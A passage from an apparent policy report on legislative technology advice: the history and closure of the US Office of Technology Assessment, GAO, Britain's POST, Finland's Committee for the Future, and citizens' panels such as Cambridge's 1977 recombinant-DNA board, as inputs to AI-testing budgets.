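- require it to publish its findings and its warnings to ministers, with a delay of up to 90 days for a company to fix a flaw and a longer one only if the intelligence committee agrees;
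- let that committee see complete findings, including material that a company considers confidential, and tell the full legislature when it has a serious concern, without revealing the secret;
- give auditors and an independent inspector access to its files and staff, and protect employees who report problems to them;
- require senior staff to publish their financial interests, bar them from working for or owning shares in companies it tests, and set a waiting period before they join one;
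- give it a separate line in the budget, so that the minister cannot quietly move its money elsewhere;
- make its powers expire after five years unless the legislature reviews its work and votes to renew them.

The waiting period is the hardest of these to set. A two-year ban might prevent someone from softening a test to please a future employer, but it could also discourage the specialists AISI recruits from industry at lower pay. A six-month wait with some pay would probably discourage fewer of them.

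## Giving legislators their own expertise

A committee that oversees an AI testing agency usually learns from the agency itself what the tests cost and how well they work. It can also ask the AI companies, but they have a stake in the answer. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett described the same problem with the government's large scientific programmes. He said committees often relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes him in explaining why Congress later hired its own experts.

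Witnesses with opposing interests will correct each other where they disagree, but a committee without technical staff may never hear about a weakness that neither side wants to raise. For example, if a test misses a danger, the agency that designed it may not say so, and a company that has passed it has no reason to.

Congress has also had fewer people to look for such gaps. According to the Belfer Center (2026), the Congressional Research Service (CRS) lost 29% of its staff between 1985 and 2015, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, lost 41%. The House and Senate science committees lost 42%.

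### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with three members from each party in each chamber, and its chair alternated between the chambers every two years. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents, and executive agencies had to give OTA the information it requested.

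Only a committee chair, OTA's board, or its director after consulting the board could start a study, although a chair could forward a request from the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's staff, which Congress capped at 143 for most of the office's last decade, ran the study, hired contractors for specialist work, and recruited an advisory panel. Erica Goldman explains in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that OTA deliberately put experts and interested groups who disagreed in the same room. Outside reviewers then criticised the draft.

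The finished report set out several options, with the arguments for and against each, and recommended none. A committee could therefore accept OTA's facts and still decide for itself how much risk to tolerate. OTA gave the report to the committee that requested it and normally also published it, though the law let the board withhold some material.

Over 23 years OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. According to Behrens's *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (2019), it released around 50 a year at its height. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995.

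### A report on missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Congress had to decide whether to pay for weapons that nobody had built, and its advice came from the officials who wanted to build them. In April 1984 OTA published *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense. Carter examined whether lasers and particle beams could destroy missiles soon after launch, and concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote to guide national policy.

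The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and experts from the missile-defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned its technical accuracy. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review it. They praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it, and Gibbons followed their advice. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence and that some OTA staff had put the political aim of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. The complaint about the reviewers had some merit, since Gibbons had chosen them to judge his own office's work.

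Congress kept funding the programme but gave it less than the president requested, providing about $1.4 billion of $1.8 billion for fiscal 1985 and about $2.8 billion of $3.7 billion for 1986. In the 1986 spending law, it also ordered OTA to produce a fuller study in classified and public versions. The public version, published in 1988, warned of a significant probability that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war, partly because nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand.

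The United States never built the shield that Reagan described. It is hard to say how much of this was OTA's doing, because members of Congress were also worried about the budget deficit and a treaty with the Soviet Union that restricted missile defences. OTA's clearest contribution was to give members a technical analysis that did not come from the Pentagon. Congress evidently found this useful enough to order more, even after the Pentagon attacked the 1984 paper.

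OTA also made enemies, including Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, who in 1988 called its work on the programme "both pernicious and distorted". Goldman notes that an Associated Press headline the same year described the office as a "nonpartisan player".

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and the new Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, wanted the cuts to start with Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, according to its closing record, *The OTA Legacy*.

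Cost alone cannot have been much of a reason, since OTA took less than 1% of what Congress spent on itself (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). Members also rejected a cheaper way to keep it. Republican representative Amo Houghton proposed cutting 50 of OTA's 190 jobs, reducing its budget to $15 million and moving its work to CRS. The House adopted a transfer of this kind, but Senate appropriators thought a merger would harm CRS, and the plan did not survive.

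Critics had a stronger case when they said OTA was slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that they often arrived after Congress had decided. Staff partly made up for this by giving briefings and testimony during a study. Delay also matters less for a subject such as missile defence, which Congress funds again every year. But an 18-month study of AI could easily describe models that companies had already replaced.

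Supporters of closing OTA argued mainly that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, said that CRS and GAO "can do the same thing as OTA", though he acknowledged that OTA had done a good job. The Republican senator Charles Grassley, who sat on OTA's board, disagreed. He told the Senate that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at GAO, and that GAO had relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own studies. Later events support Grassley. Six years after the closure, Congress began paying GAO to learn to do technology assessments, which would have been unnecessary if GAO had already been doing the same work.

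The evidence on bias is mixed. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working there. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep out of party disputes. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, though angry about missile defence, judged OTA's quality controls as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office.

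Splitting the board equally between the parties did not remove every source of partisanship. Committee chairs could order studies, and Democrats chaired every House committee until the year OTA closed, so they had more influence over its agenda than over its board. The scholar Richard Sclove argued that even a perfectly fair staff must make value judgements when deciding which effects of a technology to study, and that a report that looks purely objective can hide them.

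Goldman argues that OTA closed because too few members used it. This was partly because the law did not let most members request a study, so they had little reason to defend the office when its budget came under attack. Duffany quotes a similar verdict from Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA: "It was small, and it got lost in the dust".

### Attempts to bring it back

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it. It could therefore revive the office with a new appropriation, although congressional leaders would also have to appoint a board, which would then have to appoint an advisory council.

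Congress came closest to reviving OTA in 2019, when the House included $6 million for it in its spending bill, but the final law left the money out. Congress had commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration on whether it needed a separate technology office. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small office under a science adviser to Congress. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes the failure largely to that study.

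The academy had not examined whether reviving OTA was a good idea. AIP, which publishes news on science policy, reports that the academy thought an office like OTA would be a strong source of advice but would be hard to establish and remain politically vulnerable. Michael McCord, a member of the academy's panel, pointed out that for 25 years Congress had chosen not to revive the office. That record is a fair warning that a new office might not last, but citing it is circular when Congress has asked whether it needs one.

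In May 2025, 34 representatives, all Democrats, again asked House appropriators for $6 million. In their letter, published by the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2025), they argued that OTA had paid for itself. They said an OTA study of computers at the Social Security Administration had saved over $350 million, enough to fund OTA for about 16 years at its final budget. They also credited OTA with the abolition of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government body that subsidised alternatives to oil, and with saving tens of billions of dollars as a result. But oil prices had been falling for several years when Congress abolished the corporation, so OTA probably deserves only part of the credit.

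The request failed, and on 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, who had led the letter, and four colleagues introduced a bill to turn OTA into a Congressional Office of Technology. The only Republican among the five is Jay Obernolte (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026), who also sponsored the CAISI bill.

The new office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Scientists and engineers could join it for up to a year while on leave from universities or companies. That would bring in current knowledge, but someone who expects to return to an AI company in a few months has the same conflict of interest as a fellow whom the company pays. AIP's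 *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* records that a 2019 version of the bill would have let any member request an assessment. If the new office worked that way, it would have many more potential defenders than OTA had.

The 2026 bill does not specify an amount, but Will reports that the most recent request was for $6 million. That is less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget, adjusted for inflation, and less than a quarter of what the president requested for CAISI alone in 2027. An office with that budget could answer questions quickly but could not run many studies like the one on missile defence.

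Others have proposed alternatives to OTA. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published a draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, to create the science adviser's office that the academy had proposed. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps Congress use technology, asked for $1 million for a six-person House office that would train congressional staff to use AI tools. The training might help staff read an agency's evidence faster, but it would not give them evidence of their own.

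On 8 December 2026, appropriators released a measure with full-year funding for Congress's own operations in fiscal 2027. *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* (Nehls 2026) reports increases that include $225 million for House members' staff but nothing for a technology office. *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (Kinzler 2026), published the same day, urged the Congress that meets in January to revive the office under its old law. Supporters would then not need to pass a new law, though they would still have to secure funding.

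### What the auditors do instead

GAO began its technology assessments on a small scale. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial, and GAO studied biometric technologies for border control with advice from 35 outside experts. By April 2020 it had published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it brought its specialists together in a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. The team grew to more than 100 in about two years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress*.

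GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019, or about six a year. It also writes two-page explainers, advises members and their staff, and has started a yearly report on emerging technologies. Takano and his colleague Sean Casten argued in 2019 that "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates". GAO now looks as far as ten years ahead in its yearly report, which weakens that distinction.

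The team still has less independence than OTA had. No bipartisan board protects it, and Congress has directed its assessments through committee reports rather than a founding law. The Foundation for American Innovation also blames GAO's cautious culture and the lack of a separate budget line. *What is the OTA?*, from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, notes that some of the academy's interviewees worried staff who also work on audits might not have enough time for assessments.

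Even a well-staffed team depends on what companies disclose. In a 2025 assessment of generative AI, GAO warned that it was hard to make definite statements about the technology's risks, partly because private developers did not disclose key technical information. OTA's board had the power to issue subpoenas. Congressional committees have it too, but they need advisers who know which documents to demand.

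#### The fight over GAO's budget

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to cut GAO's funding by $396.5 million, or nearly half (Roll Call, *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts*, 2025). The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, said the cut would curb the agency's "self-directed, liberal initiatives" (Duffany, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, 2025). Democrats saw it as punishment, because GAO had been investigating whether the White House was illegally withholding money that Congress had approved. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that the cut would reduce its staff by 63% and force it to limit its work on science and technology.

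The Senate resisted the cut, and it never became law. GAO kept about $812 million for fiscal 2026, roughly what it had before. In May 2026 the House committee tried again, with a cut of about $200 million, to $611.9 million (Bloomberg Government, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*, 2026). Members had rejected an amendment to give GAO more, 33 to 27 (House Appropriations Committee, *Full Committee Votes*, 2026). In November, Senate appropriators offered $860 million, an increase of nearly 6% (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026). The December measure, part of the stopgap bill that the Senate had not yet accepted, provides $861 million.

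A dispute about withheld money thus nearly deprived Congress of much of its technology advice. A separate office would have been safer from that dispute, but possibly not from others. GAO survived two attempts to cut it because senators valued its audits, whereas OTA had few defenders outside the committees it served. But GAO has another weakness, because Dodaro has retired and the president nominates his successor, subject to the Senate's approval. Nehls wants Congress to make the choice alone, since the White House would otherwise help to pick its own auditor.

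### The British and Finnish models

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a much less expensive way to inform a legislature. Supporters in Parliament founded it in 1989 with private donations. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages. An adviser, or a doctoral student on a three-month placement, interviews specialists from universities, industry, government and campaign groups, writes a draft and sends it to outside reviewers. Like OTA's reports, the briefings make no recommendations.

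A busy member can read a POSTnote before a debate, and POST can finish one in months, so POSTnotes avoid OTA's main practical fault. However, they summarise what others know, and POST has no power to demand evidence. It could explain to MPs how AISI tests a model and why specialists disagree about the results, but it could not check the results itself.

In Finland, the experts advise a committee of 17 legislators that focuses on the long term. Parliament set up this Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each four-year term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee also chooses its own subjects and commissions outside studies. One of these, published in Finnish in 2013, ranked 100 emerging technologies by how much they might change society.

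| | OTA in 1995 | GAO's technology team | POST | Committee for the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $22 million | Part of GAO's budget | Under £1 million for much of its history | Small, from parliament's own budget |
| Staff | About 190, including contractors | More than 100 by 2021 | Around a dozen for much of its history, plus students | A handful, serving 17 members |
| Who controls it | Board of 12 members, half from each party | Head of GAO | Board of MPs, peers and outside scientists | Its members, from several parties |
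| Main use | Long studies for committees | Assessments, explainers and advice | Short briefings for both Houses | Parliament's reply to the government on the future |

The Finnish arrangement addresses the lack of demand that Goldman blames for OTA's closure, because legislators commission the studies themselves. They also question the government in public about the long term, which neither OTA nor POST could do. But the committee rarely handles bills and does not decide the budget. If it concluded that Finland was spending too little on protection against engineered pathogens, it would have to persuade the finance committee, whose members must weigh all the competing demands for money.

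Neither model would let a legislature check a claim as technical as the Pentagon's in 1984. A parliament could start with a small office like POST and give it a reserve fund to hire specialists for one or two deep studies a year. To avoid OTA's difficulties, it could let the opposition choose some of the subjects and require an early summary before the relevant budget vote. Specialists would still have to decide which effects of a technology deserved attention, which is why some European bodies, including the Danish Board of Technology, also consulted ordinary citizens.

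## Bringing citizens into the decision

The Danish Board of Technology asked small panels of ordinary people to question experts and write advice for parliament. Other public bodies rely on opinion surveys, open hearings or local votes. These methods draw on different groups of people, who know different amounts about the subject, so a method that suits one decision can give misleading results for another.

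### What each method can settle

A well-run survey of about 1,000 people measures national opinion to within about three percentage points. But many respondents will never have considered the question, so small changes in wording can change their answers, as can a prompt like the one in the extinction survey described earlier. Surveys are useful for finding out whether people care about a danger, but less reliable on how much to spend on it, even when researchers ask what people would pay.

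Citizens' juries and assemblies give people time to learn. A jury usually has one or two dozen members and an assembly about 100. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) describes the typical procedure. Organisers select members at random and provide briefing papers, field trips and talks by officials, academics, interest groups and activists. The members question the speakers, deliberate for three or four days with independent facilitators, and send a report to decision-makers. Some panels vote on each recommendation, while others look for wording that everyone can accept.

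Selection by lot is not fully random, because most people decline the invitation. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households and heard back from about 1,750 people. They chose 110 of them to match the population in age, education and other respects, including how worried they were about climate change. If they had not matched for concern, the assembly might have been made up mostly of people who already cared about the subject. An assembly on AI would similarly need to match its members to the population by how concerned they are about AI.

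Anyone can speak at a local hearing, but the people who attend are rarely typical of the town. Hearings are good for finding out who objects and what officials have overlooked. A ballot measure lets every voter decide, and the result often binds the government, but voters can only accept or reject the proposal.

### The scientists' meeting at Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists around the world to postpone the experiments that worried the group most. The following February, about 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next.

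*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest insider's account of the Asilomar meeting. Donald Fredrickson headed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it later turned the meeting's conclusions into national guidelines. Berg had the final say on the invitations. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting was over. Most sessions were technical, although a panel of lawyers warned that the public was paying for the research and would want a say. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the meeting never formally discussed it.

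On the last morning, the participants approved by a show of hands a provisional statement that most work could resume with safeguards and that some experiments should wait. Four or five people voted against it, including one who protested that he had not seen the final wording. The next day, an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The scientists deserve credit for voluntarily stopping their own work and drawing attention to its danger, since hardly anyone else knew enough to warn of it. But most of those who voted had a professional interest in resuming the work. They discussed the conditions under which research should continue, and left others to ask whether people living near a laboratory would accept the risk.

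### The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In February 1976 Harvard University advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper, and few people came. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the notice described a plan to "renovate" space for research on cells, tumours and viruses, and did not mention recombinant DNA. Harvard actually wanted a laboratory with P3 containment, the second-strictest of the four levels in the NIH guidelines.

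Several Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and scientists worried about safety invited a city councillor to hear the university's internal debate. In June a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarrelled with Harvard for years and once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He called public hearings, which filled the council chamber. Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, and the dean conceded that he would sympathise with Vellucci's position.

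In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also asked for a review board. With two extensions, the moratorium lasted about seven months.

#### Who sat on the board

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members himself. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists because they disagreed about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find experts who had not already made up their minds.

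He picked residents from different parts of the city, including a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a nurse, a structural engineer, an infectious-disease doctor, and two former city councillors, one of whom had also been mayor. Most were used to public life, so the board was not a cross-section of Cambridge. At least one member also came with earlier opinions. Scheffler notes that Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic, was aligned with Science for the People.

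Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could request laboratory plans and safety reports from the universities and, with his approval, hire scientific consultants.

#### What the board decided

The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 they announced a unanimous verdict that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines.

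The council turned almost all of their recommendations into law on 7 February by nine votes to none. Even Vellucci voted in favour. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), laboratories had to:

- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff;
- include technicians and an unaffiliated local resident on their safety committees;
- use specially weakened organisms, unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, for P3 experiments;
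- test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics;
- check as far as possible whether organisms were surviving in workers' intestines, and report any unusual illness to the city.

The ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than this. It created a city committee to inspect laboratories, set a fine of $200 a day for violations and let the health commissioner close an offending laboratory.

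The board built on the NIH guidelines, which had grown out of the scientists' meeting at Asilomar, and added protection mainly for the people most exposed to an accident, the laboratory workers and their neighbours. The ordinance also covered everyone who used the technique in Cambridge, including private companies that the NIH could not control because they took no federal money.

The board reported that its broad membership had kept it from worrying that the universities might lose grants or researchers. This helped it judge the danger independently. But a budget committee must consider what a decision costs, and the board's method offered no way to work out how much to spend on laboratory safety.

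The narrow question also left some issues out. The board said the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its remit. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that almost all the debate was about accidental release and that people ignored the possibility of bioterrorism. Governments now worry about engineered pathogens partly because they could be used for that purpose.

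#### What happened to local research

Some scientists lost time. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT or further away while their own was being built. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, complained that the city banned work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Cambridge's health commissioner acknowledged that many biologists felt severely handicapped, but suggested that the rules were a reason to create safe enough organisms if none existed.

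Companies came to Cambridge despite its rules. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, was looking for an American site in 1980. Its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one of its executives argued that the fight over regulation was finished in Cambridge, while neighbouring towns were still uncertain. The Genetics Institute, another new firm, met that uncertainty in Somerville, which had no rules. It faced 200 sceptical residents there, and a city board would not issue a permit. It then opened a laboratory in Boston after another dispute, and in 1982 settled in Cambridge.

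In 1981 the council revised the ordinance to cover large-scale production. The revision made companies help pay for enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research, and by 2024 ninety local communities had passed rules of their own. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that Cambridge's strict ordinance unexpectedly helped anchor the industry there.

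The universities were probably the greater attraction. The industry also grew quickly around San Francisco, where companies often looked for towns with lighter rules. Still, the Cambridge case is good evidence that a citizens' board doesn't have to drive research away. Scheffler's work on Biogen's internal papers also suggests that companies valued settled rules more than lenient ones.

### Denmark's consensus conferences

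Denmark routinely held panels like the one Cambridge improvised during a crisis. Its Board of Technology began in 1986 as a temporary body, and a 1995 law made it permanent and directed it to emphasise methods that involved the public directly. It held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation.

In the format Perko (2025) describes, a panel of 12 to 16 citizens spends two weekends studying the subject. The panel then questions experts, interest groups and policymakers at a public conference and writes a document that every member can support. Members seek agreement through discussion instead of majority vote. This encourages them to consider objections, but it can produce vague wording on the points where they disagree most.

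The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament later decided not to fund work on genetically engineered animals in a research programme. This is a rare case in which a citizens' panel preceded a specific decision about public research money. The panel may not have caused the decision, since members of parliament were also hearing from scientists, farmers and campaigners.

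Later panels also took on questions before parliament had settled them. In September 1995 a panel met for four days in Copenhagen to consider whether Denmark should allow gene therapy, the treatment of disease by altering a patient's genes. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* presents the panel's report as a contribution to parliament's forthcoming decisions. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed Danish members of parliament and concluded, in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, that public participation should help representative bodies assess technology rather than replace them.

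#### The loss of state funding

In November 2011 every party in the Danish parliament agreed to end the grant to the Danish Board of Technology. According to the government's bill, Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the parties wanted to add 300 million kroner to a reserve for research and used the board's grant to cover part of the cost. The board had received 10.5 million kroner in 2011, only about a thirtieth of the increase. Three days after the agreement, the heads of similar offices across Europe protested in an open letter, EPTA (2011), that Denmark was giving up a leading role.

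The board became a private foundation in June 2012 and now has to find clients for its projects. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* states that members of parliament generally valued the board's work, but that a sharper divide between left and right had reduced their demand for independent assessments. The American Office of Technology Assessment had a similar weakness, because few members of Congress needed it enough to defend it. A foundation can still run good panels, but it has to choose subjects that someone will pay for, and clients may not want to fund panels that could embarrass them.

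### Citizens and AI

In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere to run a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. About 500 people in the United States and India read briefing material, discussed it online in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to get the user's approval before acting.

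These are sensible results for a company designing a product, but a legislature cannot use them to decide whether to spend $10 million or $100 million on testing AI. The participants considered how agents should behave and were not asked to compare public testing with other uses of tax money.

In 2024, Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to advise on Europe's approach to AI. Negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel met too late to shape the most important law on its subject, though it could still influence later policy.

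#### What surveys show about priorities

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But when Gallup asked people throughout that year to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone named AI. Far more named the economy, immigration or the government.

The two results are compatible, because a person can support safety rules, which seem to cost taxpayers little, and still put money for hospitals first. Neither question required people to give up one public service for another, so an advocate who cites the 80% as support for a larger testing budget is overstating the result. The low ranking is also weak evidence against spending, since people seldom name a danger that has not yet hurt them, and a small programme can be worth its cost without being anyone's top priority.

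In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with about two-thirds for nuclear weapons and just over half for climate change. The survey took place only months after the release of ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed considerably since. A survey would be more useful to a budget committee if respondents divided a fixed sum among AI testing, pandemic defences, hospitals and roads, knowing what each already receives.

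#### The votes on data centres

Voters have made binding decisions about one part of the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states considered 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they almost always chose to restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

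Opponents of data centres campaigned mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so these votes do not show support for spending on AI safety. Someone who wants a data centre kept out of town may have no view on whether AI could escape human control. The measures also came from places where the issue was already contentious, so they are not a sample of national opinion.

They show that people will turn out to oppose a technology when they expect it to harm their community. The same was true in Cambridge, where residents worried about what would run through their sewers. A local vote gives such people real power, but a company can build in the next town instead, and a town can do nothing about a danger from a model trained elsewhere.

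### Weaknesses of citizens' panels

#### Who frames the question

The people who write a citizen panel's question can limit what the panel considers. For example, a panel asked how to make advanced AI safe may never consider whether companies should slow down. Cremer and Kemp want to use both surveys and deliberation to find out what people hope for from the far future, but a panel can explore this only if its remit allows it.

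The choice of witnesses matters just as much. A report published by IIED, a research institute in London, describes an American pilot panel that had no government sponsor and no money to pay experts. The panel heard an unbalanced set of witnesses, and its organiser admitted that nobody could know whether a better balance would have changed its conclusions. Imbalance is a serious problem for panels on AI, because AI companies can easily afford to send specialists. A steering group with members from opposing sides could approve the question and the witness list, and the panel should be able to call additional witnesses.

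#### Whether views last

People who approve a technology at one stage may object at the next. The Cambridge board unanimously accepted laboratory research in 1977. When Biogen proposed to work in East Cambridge in 1980, a former member told a public hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" of a recombinant DNA factory. Her two positions could be consistent, since an industrial plant handles far larger volumes than a laboratory. Two years later, when Biogen applied to expand, no resident came to object.

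Rules can also lapse. In 1978 the Cambridge council accidentally repealed the ordinance, and by 1979 the committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. Apparently nobody noticed the repeal until Biogen inquired in 1980. A panel's verdict on AI would go out of date faster, so a legislature should treat it as advice on the choices available at the time and ask again when those choices change.

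The wider public may also disagree with a panel, because most people have not heard the same evidence. In Ireland a citizens' assembly recommended allowing abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But in March 2024 large majorities rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that had grown out of another assembly's recommendations. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so it is hard to say whether voters were rejecting the assembly's proposals or the government's version of them.

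#### Whether anyone must act

The Cambridge council could hardly ignore the board, because the moratorium would soon expire and the council had to decide what to do. The Danish parliament was free to ignore a consensus conference. The organisers of the Stanford forum could only hope that the companies would use its results.

Making a panel's advice binding would cause a different problem, because voters cannot remove people chosen by lot and so could hold nobody accountable for the decision. A legislature can avoid both problems by promising in advance to debate the advice and to publish a reply to each recommendation within a fixed time. Legislators could still reject a recommendation, but they would have to explain why.

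#### What it costs

According to IIED, the American pilot panel cost about $60,000 and European consensus conferences typically cost $100,000 to $200,000. The organiser estimated that a national American panel would cost $300,000 to $500,000. Those figures date from the 1990s, so a national panel would cost roughly twice that estimate today. Climate Assembly UK, which had more members and met over six weekends, had a budget of £520,000, mostly from two charitable foundations.

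A $1 million panel would take a tenth of CAISI's maximum budget for 2026, which is too much to spend every year, but only 1% of the $100 million that Obernolte's bill would authorise over five years. A survey costs much less, and a legislature could run one first to find out whether the public disagrees enough to justify an assembly.

### When in the budget to ask

Citizens' advice is most useful before a legislature fixes the aims and size of a programme, when the open questions are largely about values, such as whether to protect people now or in thirty years. That means the months before a spending review in Britain, and the drafting or renewal of an authorization in the United States. By the time a US programme reaches an appropriations subcommittee, the subcommittee has a fixed total and little time.

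Organisers should give the panel specific options and the cost of each. One option might be to keep AI testing at its present size, another to double it by taking money from a named programme, and a third to make developers pay. Officials would have to supply honest estimates for each, including how uncertain the benefits are. Members could then say which option they preferred and what evidence would change their minds, which would be more useful than a general statement that safety matters.

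Citizen panels have much less to offer on estimating probabilities and choosing projects. A dozen citizens cannot work out the chance of an engineered pandemic in two weekends, even if diverse groups can help with estimates. Panel members can still ask why the experts disagree and who would be hurt if the lower estimate were wrong.

Officials should hold local hearings later, once they have a likely site but before they sign contracts. In 1980 the reconvened Cambridge board found that some buildings near Biogen's site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer.

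## Judging results and deciding when to stop

In Cambridge, the board could find a leaking pipe and Biogen could deal with it. A legislature that pays to prevent a rare catastrophe seldom gets such clear evidence. If no catastrophe follows, the spending may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary.

When a disaster is rare, years without one give legislators very little evidence about whether a programme works. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and legislators think a programme is equally likely to halve that chance or to do nothing. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 95.1% (0.995¹⁰) if the programme works and 90.4% (0.99¹⁰) if it does not. After such a decade, legislators should therefore raise their confidence in the programme from 50% to only about 51%. They would need about 580 years without a disaster to reach 95%. For a flood with a 50%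 chance of happening each year, ten years without one would justify about 98% confidence.

Four kinds of evidence can partly replace a count of disasters: progress towards an intermediate target, tests of readiness, independent audits, and comparisons with places that spent less. They can also mislead. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries for epidemic preparedness, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both later had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than Japan or New Zealand, which ranked much lower.

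### Congress's targets for asteroids

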